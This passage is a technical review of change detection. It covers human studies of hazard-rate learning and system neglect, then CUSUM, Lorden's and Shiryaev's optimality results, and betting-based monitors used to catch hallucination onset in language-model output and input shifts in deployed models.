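For the dots, "just after a change" means the display ended less than 300 milliseconds after the last reversal. When the evidence was strong, performance was nearly the same across hazard rates, again as the rule predicts. With easily visible motion, people were more than 90% correct within half a second of a reversal in both sessions.

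People had therefore only partly learned the hazard rates. Glaze and colleagues estimated the rate each person seemed to be using by fitting the rule to that person's choices. In the triangles task, the fitted rate rose by only about 0.4 for each increase of 1 in the true rate, and it was too high when the true rate was low and too low when the true rate was high. If the two rates are equal at 0.5, someone facing a true rate of 0.05 behaves as if it were 0.32. That lowers the limit on the log-odds from 2.9 nats to about 0.75, which makes the person far too ready to see a change. In the dots task, people treated one reversal every ten seconds as one every three seconds.

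The error was just as large in the last 200 trials of each block, so too little practice doesn't explain it. A sensible prior doesn't seem to explain it either, because an observer who began with all rates equally likely and recognized most of the switches would estimate a rate close to 0.05 after several hundred trials. Glaze and colleagues suggest that people may come to the task strongly expecting that nothing is perfectly stable or extremely unstable.

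The evidence that people use this particular rule is weaker than the evidence that they adapt to the hazard rate. It fitted 34 of the 48 people in the triangles task better than a leaky accumulator, and also 34 better than full accumulation up to a limit. But the second difference was very small, and simulations showed that the task could barely tell those two models apart. Kilpatrick and colleagues likewise warn that simpler approximations can fit such data well. (They also describe a study of rats that listened to two streams of clicks and had to identify the faster one. When the faster stream switched unpredictably, trained rats discounted old clicks at close to the ideal rate on average.)

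### System neglect

If people adjust too little to how often the world changes, they should be slow to detect change in some environments and hasty in others. Massey and Wu (2005) made this prediction in *Detecting Regime Shifts* and called it system neglect. They proposed that people pay most attention to the signals they see and too little to how often the system producing them changes and how informative its signals are.

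The experiments used two urns, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue. A computer drew balls from the red urn at first, but before each draw it could switch permanently to the blue one. The screen always showed the probability of a switch and the proportions in each urn, so people didn't have to learn the hazard rate.

These numbers should make a large difference. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If the urns are 60/40 mixtures and the switch probability is 5%, the chance that a switch has happened is 17%. If the urns are 90/10 mixtures and the switch probability is 20%, the chance is about 97%.

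In the first experiment, 40 people estimated the probability of a switch after each of ten draws, in 18 trials covering 12 combinations of urns and switch probabilities. In the most unstable system with the most precise signals, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by 12. In the most stable and noisiest system, it should have raised the estimate by 6 points but raised it by 2.

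Massey and Wu count this as more underreaction in the unstable system, because people fell short of the correct change by 11 points there and by only 3 or 4 in the stable one. As a proportion of the correct change, however, people fell further short in the stable system, so which system shows more underreaction depends on the scale.

A model fitted to all the conditions gives clearer support. People behaved as if a switch probability of 2% were about 3.4% and one of 20% were about 10%, which reduces a tenfold difference to a threefold one. They also treated a blue ball as favoring a switch by 2 to 1 with the 60/40 urns, where the correct figure is 1.5 to 1, and by about 5.5 to 1 with the 90/10 urns, where it is 9 to 1.

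Random errors could produce a similar pattern, because when the right answer is close to 100%, mistakes can only be too low. To avoid this, Massey and Wu's second experiment used sequences for which the right answer was near 40%, 50% or 60% in every system. The 32 participants still gave estimates that were too high in stable, noisy systems and too low in unstable, precise ones. Of 27 comparisons between systems, 23 went in the predicted direction.

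The third experiment measured actions by having fifty students predict the color of the next ball, with nine cents for each correct prediction. The best policy is to predict blue as soon as the next ball is more likely to come from the blue urn than from the red one. When people first predicted blue, the probability that the switch had already happened averaged 90% in the most unstable and precise system and 11% in the most stable and noisy one.

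After a run of red balls, a single blue ball justifies predicting blue in the unstable, precise system, but it takes five or six in a row in the stable, noisy one. However, people seem to have needed roughly the same number of blue balls in both systems. A probability of 11% is about what one blue ball produces in the stable, noisy system, and 90% lies between what one and two produce in the unstable, precise system.

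The 11% figure probably exaggerates people's haste somewhat. It is based on the first time a participant predicted blue, so a stray guess early in a trial counts as a detected change, and a slow build-up of evidence leaves more time for stray guesses. The second experiment, which used probabilities, doesn't have this problem and found the same pattern.

People in these experiments therefore underreacted most often where changes were frequent and overreacted most often where changes were rare. These results don't fit the idea that long stability makes people complacent.

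### Does experience help?

Massey and Wu changed the urns and the switch probability after every trial, which may have made any one system hard to learn. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 people a single system for 20 trials of ten draws. After each trial, the screen showed which urn each ball had come from.

System neglect became only slightly weaker with practice, and average performance didn't improve. An earlier draft on the experiment, Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to Detect Change*, gives some idea of how persistent the pattern was. In the last four trials, 39 of 48 comparisons between systems still went in the predicted direction. (The draft reported a small overall improvement in performance, which the published version does not.)

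The average hides large differences, as people improved significantly in some of the systems with precise signals but not in others. The published paper attributes part of this to how consistent the feedback was. In systems with less consistent feedback, the reaction that would have earned the most on one trial is a poor guide to the next, so people who learn from their last mistake may learn the wrong lesson. People who already reacted almost ideally at the start also had less room to improve.

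Experience may not correct slow or hasty detection. A person who watches a noisy, stable process sees few real changes and many false signs of change. Even with complete feedback afterwards, they may not learn how much weight each sign deserved.

### Too little trust in old evidence

It is easier to see how people use old evidence when they estimate a quantity than when they choose between two regimes. Meijer, Barumerli and Baumgartner (2025), in *How relevant is the prior?*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 29 people followed a sequence of sounds and lights along a semicircle. The positions scattered around a hidden center, with a standard deviation of 10 or 20 degrees. Before each stimulus, the center had a 15% chance of jumping to a new random position. The sequence stopped without warning, and the person had to predict where the next stimulus would appear.

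The ideal strategy is to average all the stimuli since the last jump. If a new stimulus lands near the old average, the difference is probably noise, so the observer should add the stimulus to the average. If it lands far away, the center has probably jumped, so the observer should discard the old average and start again from the new stimulus. People did roughly this. The further a stimulus landed from the old average, the less that average influenced their answer.

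But participants gave the old average too little weight throughout. Their errors shrank between the first and second stimulus after a jump, but did not shrink significantly with further stimuli. When Meijer and colleagues fitted the hazard rate to each person's answers, most values were far above 15%. Even the people they describe as having relatively low rates had values of up to 55%.

Meijer and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the high fitted jump rates mean people expected too many jumps. First, someone who sees a jump behind every large surprise should also think the noise is small, but people's fitted noise levels were reasonably accurate. Second, anyone who expected the center to jump before almost every stimulus should have answered near the middle of the semicircle, the safest guess about a random new position, but people didn't. They think the high rates reflect a general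 reluctance to rely on old evidence, perhaps because people wanted to avoid the large errors that come from missing a jump.

This reading may also apply to the triangles and the dots. A fitted hazard rate describes how quickly a person discards old evidence, and a person can do that without any belief about how often the world changes.

### Does a long stable period slow people down?

None of these experiments varied only the stable period, so none directly measured how human delay depends on n₀. Their results can still rule out some possibilities.

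A delay proportional to the stable period is hard to reconcile with results from the dots task. In the slower session, the motion often continued in one direction for several seconds before it reversed. A fixed-world learner would need about the same amount of time after the reversal to change its answer, but people nearly always identified the new direction within half a second when the motion was easy to see. For the triangles task, Glaze and colleagues used people's choices to estimate how much of a belief survived from one trial to the next. At low hazard rates, the surviving part leveled off as beliefs grew stronger, which is also consistent with a limit.

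Logarithmic growth is much harder to rule out because the stable periods were short. Massey and Wu's trials ended after ten draws, regimes in the triangles task lasted 20 trials on average at the lowest hazard rate, and the hidden center in Meijer and colleagues' task stayed in place for about seven stimuli. For an observer who learns the hazard rate, doubling the stable period from 10 to 20 observations adds only 0.7 nats to the limit. Differences between people would easily hide an effect of that size.

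One result suggests that people can hold on to an old belief for too long. In the slow session of the dots task, when the motion was hard to see and had just reversed, people answered correctly 7% of the time, while the ideal rule fitted to the same people predicted 35%. The figure is uncertain because there were only 13 participants (its standard error is 11 percentage points), but it goes against the general tendency to discard old evidence too quickly.

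The instructions may matter as much as the stable period. Everyone in these experiments knew that changes would come, and many were probably watching for them. Meijer and colleagues note that people behave differently in experiments where successive stimuli are unrelated and nobody mentions change. In those experiments, people's reports are often biased toward the previous stimulus, even though it carries no information about the current one. One explanation is that people have learned from everyday life that the world is usually stable. If so, people with no reason to look for a change are the most likely to miss one, and no such people took part in these experiments.

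## An alarm that knows both regimes: from factory inspection to language-model errors

An alarm has to do less than the learners described so far. It must sound soon after the old regime ends, but it doesn't have to estimate the current regime accurately at every moment. In 1954 E. S. Page published the cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure for this task. Its designer must know what the data look like both before and after the change. With this knowledge, the detection delay, counted here from the change point to the alarm, doesn't grow with the length of the stable period.

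### Page's running sum

Shewhart's earlier charts judged each measurement on its own. This made them simple but, as Veeravalli and Banerjee point out, slow to detect small changes. Page's procedure also uses past measurements. After each observation, it adds the log-odds evidence for the new regime to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, the procedure resets it to zero, and if the sum reaches a threshold, the alarm sounds:

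new sum = max(0, old sum + evidence from the latest observation)

For the drop to 20%, a failed call adds 1.39 nats and a successful one subtracts 1.39. Suppose the threshold is 5 nats and the service breaks after the sixth call:

| Call | Result | Sum without resets | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | −1.39 | 0 |
| 2 | success | −2.77 | 0 |
| 3 | failure | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| 4 | success | −2.77 | 0 |
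| 5 | success | −4.16 | 0 |
| 6 | success | −5.55 | 0 |
| 7 (first after the break) | failure | −4.16 | 1.39 |
| 8 | failure | −2.77 | 2.77 |
| 9 | success | −4.16 | 1.39 |
| 10 | failure | −2.77 | 2.77 |
| 11 | failure | −1.39 | 4.16 |
| 12 | failure | 0 | 5.55 (alarm) |

The sum without resets is the log-odds of a fixed-world learner with two hypotheses. When CUSUM sounds its alarm at call 12, that learner has only just returned to even odds. After 1,000 healthy calls instead of six, the learner would be much further from even odds, but CUSUM would most likely be at zero, because about three-quarters of healthy calls leave it there.

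A success can therefore cancel earlier evidence of a change, but successes can't accumulate as evidence for the old regime. The drawback is that CUSUM doesn't record how reliable the service has been, so a sum of zero after ten healthy calls looks the same as a sum of zero after ten thousand.

The reset is also statistically justified. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the sum always equals the evidence for a change at the past date that best fits the data, or zero if no date fits better than "no change yet".

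The mean delay is longest when the sum is at zero at the time of the change. With the threshold of 5 nats, this delay is 6.1 calls. After a long healthy period, the mean delay is about 5.7 calls, because a recent stray failure has sometimes already raised the sum above zero.

### The shortest possible delay

Page designed CUSUM to be practical and didn't prove that it was the best possible rule. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that it nearly is. If a rule's average run length (ARL) must be at least γ, then for large γ

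worst-case mean delay ≥ about ln γ / D(new‖old)

For γ = 10,000, the rule needs about 9.2 nats of evidence. Dividing by the evidence from each call gives about 11 calls for the drop to 20% and 88 for the drop to 60%. The length of the stable period, n₀, doesn't appear in the formula, so these figures are the same after a hundred healthy calls or a million. The evidence required is now ln γ, which the designer chooses, instead of a lead that grows with every healthy call. Raising the ARL from 10,000 to 100 million would only double the delay.

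One half of the proof shows that CUSUM achieves this delay. CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ is equivalent to starting a new test at every call and sounding the alarm as soon as any test stops. Each test adds up the evidence from its first call onward, without resets, and stops if the total reaches ln γ. While the service is healthy, any one test has a chance of at most 1/γ of ever stopping, because the probability of ever accumulating k nats of evidence for a false hypothesis is at most e⁻ᵏ. *Beyond boundaries* gives Lorden's theorem that the ARL of the whole collection is then at least γ. The delay is no longer than that of the test that starts right after the change, which needs about ln γ / D(new‖old) calls.

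The other half shows that no rule can do much better. Lorden relied on the known optimality of an earlier sequential test, but Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, give a more direct argument. They divide the calls into blocks slightly shorter than ln γ / D(new‖old). If the ARL is at least γ, a false alarm must be very unlikely in at least one block. Given no earlier alarm, its probability there is at most the block's length divided by γ. They then suppose that the service breaks at the start of that block.

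An alarm within the block must rest on either weak evidence (at most c nats) or strong evidence (more than c). An alarm on weak evidence is at most eᶜ times as likely after the break as before, so if c is somewhat below ln γ, its probability is still close to zero. Strong evidence would justify an alarm, but a block this short rarely supplies it. The alarm therefore almost always comes after the block has ended.

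Lorden's formula gives only the leading term of the delay, so it can be quite inaccurate at realistic values of γ. For the drop to 20%, a CUSUM that sounds when the sum reaches six net failures has an ARL of 9,090 and a mean delay of 9.4 calls, compared with 11 from the formula. For the drop to 60%, a CUSUM with an ARL of 10,000 has a mean delay of about 56 calls, compared with 88 from the formula. The formula is therefore a better guide to how delay grows with γ than to the delay at a given γ.

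George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case mean delay, in Lorden's sense, of any rule with at least the same ARL. The delays of 9.4 and about 56 calls are therefore the minimums at those ARLs. The earlier rule, which waits for five failures in a row, has longer delays after both drops, even though it gives false alarms more than twice as often.

Veeravalli and Banerjee write that, under Pollak's milder measure of the worst case, CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are rare, but some related procedures do slightly better.

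### Preparing for the wrong change

Choosing the wrong new regime can matter much more. A designer may prepare for a collapse to 20% when the success rate actually slips to 60%, or the reverse. With an ARL of roughly 10,000 in each case, the mean delays are:

| | Actual drop to 20% | Actual drop to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM designed for a drop to 20% | 9.4 calls | 126 calls |
| CUSUM designed for a drop to 60% | about 13 calls | about 56 calls |

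The CUSUM designed for a collapse is slow to detect the smaller drop because successes still outnumber failures. Its sum tends to fall even after the change, so it raises an alarm only after a chance run of failures. Raising the threshold from six net failures to seven increases the delay from 126 calls to 206.

Designing for the smaller drop is safer. If the service collapses, this CUSUM accumulates an average of 0.50 nats per call instead of 0.83, so detection takes only about four more calls. A designer who is unsure how bad the change will be should usually prepare for the smallest change worth detecting.

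Lorden also studied a rule that considers many possible new regimes at once. For each possible change date, it uses the new success rate that best fits the calls since then. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, this rule achieves the leading term ln γ / D(new‖old) for every size of change, within a broad family of distributions. However, it generally has to go back over the entire record at each step, whereas CUSUM stores a single number. Later versions reduce the work by using only a window of recent observations.

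### When the date of the change has a prior

CUSUM doesn't need to know how likely a change is at any given time. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved a version of the problem in which the designer does know this. The change is permanent, and its date has a geometric prior, which means that the hazard rate h is constant. The rule tracks the odds that the change has already happened:

new odds = [(old odds + h) / (1 − h)] × (probability of the result if broken ÷ probability if healthy)

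The alarm sounds when the probability that a change has already happened reaches a threshold. A threshold of 1 − α keeps the probability of an alarm before the change at or below α. If the threshold makes the probability of such an early alarm exactly α, no other rule that keeps it at or below α has a shorter average delay.

Adding h at every step has much the same effect as CUSUM's reset. The old regime's lead can't keep growing through a long stable period, just as it can't for the observer who expects change.

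Tartakovsky (2006), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems*, describes a general theory of this rule that he developed with Veeravalli. As α becomes small,

mean delay ≈ ln(1/α) / [D(new‖old) + |ln(1 − h)|]

The theory also covers observations that depend on one another, provided the average evidence per observation settles reliably enough to a steady rate. That rate replaces D(new‖old).

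The extra term in the denominator comes from dividing by 1 − h in the update. With each call, whatever its result, it becomes less likely that the old regime has lasted this long. At h = 0.01, this adds about 0.01 nats per call, which is negligible next to the 0.83 nats from a drop to 20% but about a tenth of the evidence from a drop to 60%. With α = 0.01, the formula gives a delay of about 5.5 calls for the large drop, with or without the extra term. For the small drop, the term shortens the delay from 44 calls to 40.

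The prior alone could justify an alarm even if the data contained no information. At h = 0.01, the chance that the service has lasted beyond 459 calls is just under 1%, so a rule could ignore every result, sound the alarm at that point and still meet the limit of α = 0.01. The prior's contribution disappears if very late changes are not rare enough, as with the switch prior discussed earlier, under which the probability of a change at time t falls roughly as 1/t².

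Like Lorden's formula, this one predicts the growth in delay better than the delay itself. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated measurements whose mean rises by one standard deviation, with h = 0.01. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer, from about 5.6 in 1,000 to 5.6 in a million, lengthened the mean delay from 13.9 to 27.6 observations. The formula predicts an increase of 13.5 observations, close to the simulated 13.7, but both of its delays are about four observations too short. One reason is that the log-odds of a change are well below zero when the change occurs, and the formula leaves out the evidence needed to raise them to zero.

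Tartakovsky's own paper studies the stricter lifetime limit on false alarms mentioned earlier, under which the delay does depend on when the change comes.

### Betting when the distributions are unknown

Many measurements can take more values than success or failure. Suppose the program records the fraction of each response that is corrupted, from 0 to 1. The designer may know that this fraction averages at most 20% in a healthy service, but nothing else about its distribution before or after a change. Ram and Ramdas show that a detector can still achieve the best possible leading term for the delay.

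Their detector works like a group of gamblers. A new gambler arrives before every observation with one unit of money and bets that the values will average more than m, the highest mean allowed under the old regime. After an observation x, a gambler who stakes a fraction λ has their money multiplied by

1 + λ(x/m − 1)

In the old regime, these bets can't make money on average. After n observations the gamblers have put in n units, so their expected total is at most n. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches γ, a false alarm therefore takes at least γ observations on average.

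After a change raises the mean above m, a gambler who arrives at the right moment and stakes a suitable fraction gets richer exponentially. The best fraction is unknown, so the detector divides the money among many fractions.

In the running example, x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and m = 0.2. A stake of three-quarters multiplies the money by 4 after a failure and by 1/4 after a success. Bayes' rule changes the odds of a drop to 20% by the same factors. A stake of one-quarter gives factors of 2 and 3/4, which match the drop to 60%. Betting many different fractions therefore prepares for many sizes of change at once.

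The delay is about ln γ divided by the smallest KL divergence between the new distribution and any distribution with a mean of at most m. Ram and Ramdas prove that no rule can improve on this leading term if it must keep the ARL at γ or more for every such old distribution. For success-or-failure data, the smallest divergence is D(new‖old), so the leading term is the same as if the designer had known both regimes.

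At practical values of γ, though, dividing the money can cause a noticeable delay. If only 1% of it goes to the best fraction, that share has to grow by another 4.6 nats to trigger the alarm alone. That could take up to about 6 more calls after the drop to 20% and 44 more after the drop to 60%, although money on nearby fractions would shorten the delay. The extra delay becomes negligible only when ln γ is much larger than 4.6. The detector also needs a correct value for m, so it doesn't solve the problem of an unknown baseline.

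### Detecting when a language model starts to make things up

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies Lorden's bound to text from language models. The old regime is text faithful to its source, and the new regime begins at the first token (a word or part of a word) of a false or unsupported passage. A monitor checks the text as it appears and should raise an alarm before much of that passage reaches the user.

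The test data come from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. Of the 2,700 test texts, 943 have at least one such passage. For each token, the monitor receives 33 measurements, including the probability the model assigned to the token and signals of whether the text follows from its source. The study estimates that these measurements supply about 3.5 nats of evidence per token after the change. With an ARL of 100, the floor on detection delay is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

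No detector in the study came close to this. The fastest fed a CUSUM with the output of a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one token to the next.

| Detector, at an ARL of 100 | Mean delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear model, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
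| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

Even 11.5 tokens is a long delay here, because marked passages average only about 11 tokens, so a typical passage is over by the time the alarm sounds. The delays also leave out the onsets the detectors missed. If each miss counts as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the average rises to between 56 and 66 tokens.

These results also come from a lenient setting. The texts average about 126 tokens, so an ARL of 100 allows roughly one false alarm per text. Some of the detections may be luck, since a random alarm at this rate would have about a one-in-four chance of sounding within 30 tokens of an onset.

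The study attributes most of the ninefold gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens to the score that goes into the CUSUM. The network reduces the 33 measurements to a single number that provides only 0.78 nats of usable evidence per token instead of 3.5. That alone would raise the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. Much of the lost evidence is in the spread of the measurements, which differs between faithful and unsupported text much more than their averages do. This kind of running sum best detects shifts in the average.

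The remaining factor of about two is harder to explain. Neighboring tokens have very similar scores, so each token adds less new evidence than the formula assumes. However, the standard correction for this predicts a delay of 126 tokens, far longer than the actual delay. The study concludes that neither formula is accurate when detection is this fast.

Several attempts to recover the lost evidence failed. Rescaling the network's confidence can't help, because it scales the threshold and the evidence by the same factor. A more flexible adjustment raised the usable evidence by only 12%. The study also had a model write each answer five more times and measured how far the new versions contradicted the original. This added an estimated 0.83 nats of information per token, but the retrained detector was no faster.

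Part of the gap may come from an error in the floor. The 3.5-nat figure treats each token's measurements as independent of those around them, but some measurements cover several tokens at once. Because of this overlap, each token adds less new evidence, so the true floor is probably higher than 1.3 tokens. A different method of estimating the divergence gives 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens, but it doesn't correct for the overlap either.

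Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one shortened the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding Page's CUSUM procedure to the nonlinear score shortened it by another 4.5. CUSUM is already close to the best way to add up evidence, so a monitor that is still slow probably needs a better measure of how much evidence each observation provides.

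## A monitor that may almost never give a false alarm: watching a deployed model

CUSUM's delay doesn't grow with the stable period, but a CUSUM that runs for long enough is certain to give a false alarm. This is acceptable if checking an alarm takes a minute, but less so if each alarm means taking a machine-learning model out of service or retraining it. Some operators therefore want a stricter guarantee that the chance of the monitor ever giving a false alarm is at most α, for example 1%. With this guarantee, however, the delay from the change point to the alarm grows with the logarithm of the stable period.

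*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, by Tuo Liu, Drew Prinster and Francesco Orabona, applies the guarantee to models already in use. A model's inputs can change when a hospital replaces a scanner or a camera lens degrades. The correct answers often arrive late or never, so the operator can't rely on tracking the model's accuracy. The monitor computes one score for each input, such as the model's uncertainty about its answer, and checks whether the distribution of the scores has changed.

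### Betting against the old regime

The guarantee comes from testing by betting, which Ram and Ramdas's detector also uses. Here a single gambler starts with one unit of money. No bet can make money on average in the old regime, so the gambler's wealth measures the evidence against that regime. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes such bets as a replacement for the p-value, the most common measure of statistical evidence. One advantage is that they also suit unplanned tests.

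The alarm sounds when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality, proved by Jean Ville in 1939, limits the chance of this ever happening in the old regime to at most α. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 1/α would end with more than α × 1/α = 1 unit on average, which is impossible if no bet is favorable. The inequality has no time limit, so the operator can check the wealth after every observation. With α = 0.01, the gambler has to turn 1 unit into 100, which takes 4.6 nats of evidence.

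### Three growth rates for one broken service

In the running example, a gambler who stakes three-quarters of their money on each call loses an average of 0.83 nats of log-wealth per healthy call. After 1,000 healthy calls, the gambler needs about 1,000 broken ones to win the money back and about six more to reach 100 units. This log-wealth is the same running total that slows the fixed-world learner.

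A more cautious gambler, who always stakes 5%, loses only 0.0046 nats per healthy call but gains only 0.14 nats per broken call. The total loss still grows in proportion to the length of the stable period.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona instead divide the one unit among many gamblers, each with a different start date. Each of them holds cash until that date, so the gambler who starts right after the break has lost nothing. The difficulty is that this gambler's share is small. To raise the alarm alone, it must earn about

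ln(1/α) + ln n₀ + 2 ln ln n₀ + 0.4 nats

The terms after ln(1/α) make up for the small share. They grow slowly because the method reserves a lot of money for late starters. After 1,000 observations 10% is left, and after a million 5% is. If the shares shrank by 1% with each call instead, every healthy call would add 0.01 nats to the evidence needed for an alarm, and the delay would again grow in proportion to n₀.

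| Approximate delay after the drop to 20%, α = 0.01 | n₀ = 1,000 | n₀ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One gambler, always staking 75% | 1,006 calls | 100,006 calls |
| One gambler, always staking 5% | 68 calls | 3,400 calls |
| A new gambler at every call, staking 75% | 19 calls | 26 calls |
| CUSUM with an ARL of 9,090 (no lifetime limit) | 9.4 calls | 9.4 calls |

In Ram and Ramdas's detector, by contrast, each new gambler brings one unit of money. Late gamblers start with as much money as early ones, so the delay can stay constant. But the total stake keeps growing, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm.

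Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, build both versions of a more general detector and also find that the stricter limit adds a delay of order ln n₀. Their detector doesn't know in advance which distributions count as normal. If the new regime had been there from the start, it would therefore have to stay silent forever with probability at least 1 − α. A finite stretch of old data can't completely rule out that possibility, so there is always some chance that the detector never reacts to a real change. The mean delay is therefore infinite, so Saha and Ramdas instead bound the delay with high probability.

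### Why no monitor can avoid the logarithm

A cleverer bet can't remove the logarithmic growth. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that for any monitor with a lifetime false-alarm limit of α, and any large t, some change point between t and 2t has a mean delay of at least

[(1 − α)² / 4] × ln(t/α) / D(new‖old)

minus a term of order ln ln t. This holds even for a monitor that knows both regimes exactly.

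The proof splits the 1,000 calls after call 1,000 into 250 windows of four. The first alarm can fall in only one window, so if the service stays healthy, the windows' chances of containing it add up to at most 1%. At least one window therefore has a chance of 1 in 25,000 or less.

Suppose the service breaks at the start of that window. For the monitor to have an even chance of reacting within four calls, the probability of an alarm in the window must rise from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 2. A standard inequality for KL divergence shows that this takes at least 4.4 nats of evidence on average, but four broken calls supply only 3.3. So no monitor can give every break an even chance of being caught within four calls.

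A longer watch means that more windows share the same 1%. Between calls one million and two million there are 250,000 windows of four calls, and the evidence needed in the least favored one rises by another 3.5 nats. (The proof of Lorden's bound also uses blocks of time, but an ARL limit gives each block an allowance that doesn't shrink as the watch goes on.)

The theorem is stated for "some change point" because a monitor can be more sensitive at some times than at others. It could use much of its false-alarm allowance around call 1,500 and react very quickly to a break there, but it would then have to be slower at other times.

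For n₀ = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the ratio ln(n₀/α) / D(new‖old) is about 14 calls for the drop to 20% and 110 for the drop to 60%. These figures indicate the scale of the delay, but the proven minimum is much lower. For the larger drop, the factor multiplying the ratio reduces 14 calls to 3.4, and the remaining terms reduce that to about 1.7. Much of this reduction comes from a crude step that converts a mean delay into a typical one. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives a sharper result for late changes, deriving the shortest window in which a monitor can reliably detect them and an alarm that achieves this to leading order.

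This is consistent with CUSUM's constant delay. Lorden's bound requires about ln γ nats of evidence for an ARL of γ. A CUSUM with that ARL has roughly an n₀/γ chance of a false alarm during n₀ healthy calls, as long as this chance is small. Keeping the chance at α requires γ = n₀/α, and the bound on the delay then becomes ln(n₀/α) / D(new‖old). The CUSUM in the table is faster because it allows more false alarms. It has about a 10% chance of giving one in the first 1,000 healthy calls, and would give about 11 in 100,000.

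This monitor's delay grows with ln n₀ because it must spread a fixed allowance of false alarms over more dates. An observer who learns the hazard rate has a delay that also grows with ln n₀, but because the observer treats a long quiet period as evidence that changes are rare. The monitor's delay does not depend on that inference.

### A watch with an end date

Most monitors don't run forever. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, limit the chance of a false alarm only up to a horizon of T observations. They measure delay by latency, the number of observations within which the detector almost always reacts, wherever the change comes. For large T, they prove that

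latency ≥ about [ln T + ln(1/α)] / K

where K is the logarithm of the average probability ratio under the new regime:

K = ln Σ P(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)], with P the new regime and Q the old one

D(new‖old) averages the logarithms of the same ratios, so K is always larger. For the drop to 20%, the average ratio is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 3.25, so K is 1.18 and D is 0.83. For the drop to 60%, K is 0.22 and D is 0.105.

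In betting terms, D is the rate at which a typical gambler's wealth grows after the change. K is the growth rate of the average wealth across many gamblers, an average dominated by a few very lucky ones. Because K is larger than D, the bound is weaker than it would be with D. With T = 1,000 and α = 0.01, it gives about 10 calls for the drop to 20%, while using D would give 14. K appears in the bound because the proof uses average wealth to control lucky runs. Over long windows the evidence per observation settles close to D, so K reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of detection.

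Huang and Veeravalli also show that CUSUM's delay grows only logarithmically if its threshold rises with time. After n observations the threshold is ln(c nʳ/α), where r is slightly above 1 and c is a constant that depends on r. With r = 1.1 and α = 0.01, the threshold is 14.6 nats at call 1,000 and 19.6 at call 100,000. The corresponding delays after the drop to 20% are about 18 and 24 calls, close to the figures for the restarting gamblers. The program still has to store only one running sum.

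They simulated measurements whose mean rises by one standard deviation, with horizons T from 5,000 to 100,000. Latency rose linearly with ln T but stayed well above the lower bound. They think the main reason is that the bound also covers detectors that are given T in advance, which theirs are not. A detector given T can spread its false-alarm allowance evenly over the whole watch. It may then be as slow to detect a break at call 10 as one near the end, because its delay depends on the total length of the watch, not on how long the service has been working normally.

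### Results on simulated scores and photographs

The operator of a real model doesn't know the old regime exactly, so Liu, Prinster and Orabona use a fixed reference set of scores from normal operation. Each new score's rank is the share of reference scores that are no higher than it. In the old regime the ranks average about one-half, so the gamblers bet that the average will be above or below one-half.

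A finite reference set represents normal behavior slightly inaccurately, and a gambler could profit from its errors even when nothing has changed. To prevent this, every bet carries a penalty proportional to its size. With 1,000 reference scores, the penalty cancels any gain from an average rank within about 0.04 of one-half.

The tax makes constant bets even less suitable for late changes. A smaller bet reduces the losses before the change and the gains after it by the same factor, so betting less no longer shortens recovery. If the mean score rises by one standard deviation after 4,000 observations without a change, any constant bet needs, on average, at least about 660 more observations to raise the alarm, assuming that the reference set has no bias.

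The earlier method in their comparison, the conditional conformal test martingale, has the same reference set and tax but only one gambler, who adjusts the bet after each observation. The new method starts a gambler at every observation, and each of them spreads its money over all possible constant bets. These are the median delays for a rise of one standard deviation, with 1,000 reference scores, α = 0.05 and 100 runs per row:

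| Quiet observations before the shift | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 200 | 44 | 43 |
| 600 | 73 | 48 |
| 4,000 | 216 | 54 |

The earlier method's delay rose ninefold. After the first 200 quiet observations, it grew by about 43 observations for every additional 1,000. The new method's delay grew by about 4 observations each time the quiet period became 2.7 times as long. The pattern was the same for larger shifts and gradual drifts, although the gap between the two methods was narrower for drifts.

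The earlier method, however, was slow because its bet had settled near zero during the quiet period and took many observations to move away. Lost wealth doesn't explain the delay, since the method's median log-wealth was between −1 and 0 when the shift came, leaving it almost nothing to recover. The cause is therefore closer to the falling learning rate of a full-history average than to the losses of a constant bet.

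The new method also performed better in the experiments than its guarantee requires. When this shift came after 4,000 quiet observations, the measured mean delay was 56 observations, while the proven upper limit is more than 15,000. The theory predicts the logarithmic shape, but its constants are far too large to use for planning.

A more realistic test used ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The score was an image classifier's uncertainty about each picture. After 8,000 clean photographs, the new method needed a median of 51 corrupted ones to raise the alarm, and the earlier method needed 245. The new method detected 82% of the corruptions within 100 photographs, and the earlier method detected none. Digital distortions were the hardest for both methods to detect, with medians of about 131 photographs for the new one and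 426 for the earlier one.

These tests used the earlier method's original settings, and other settings might have narrowed the gap. But the best settings depend on how long the quiet period will last, which an operator doesn't know.

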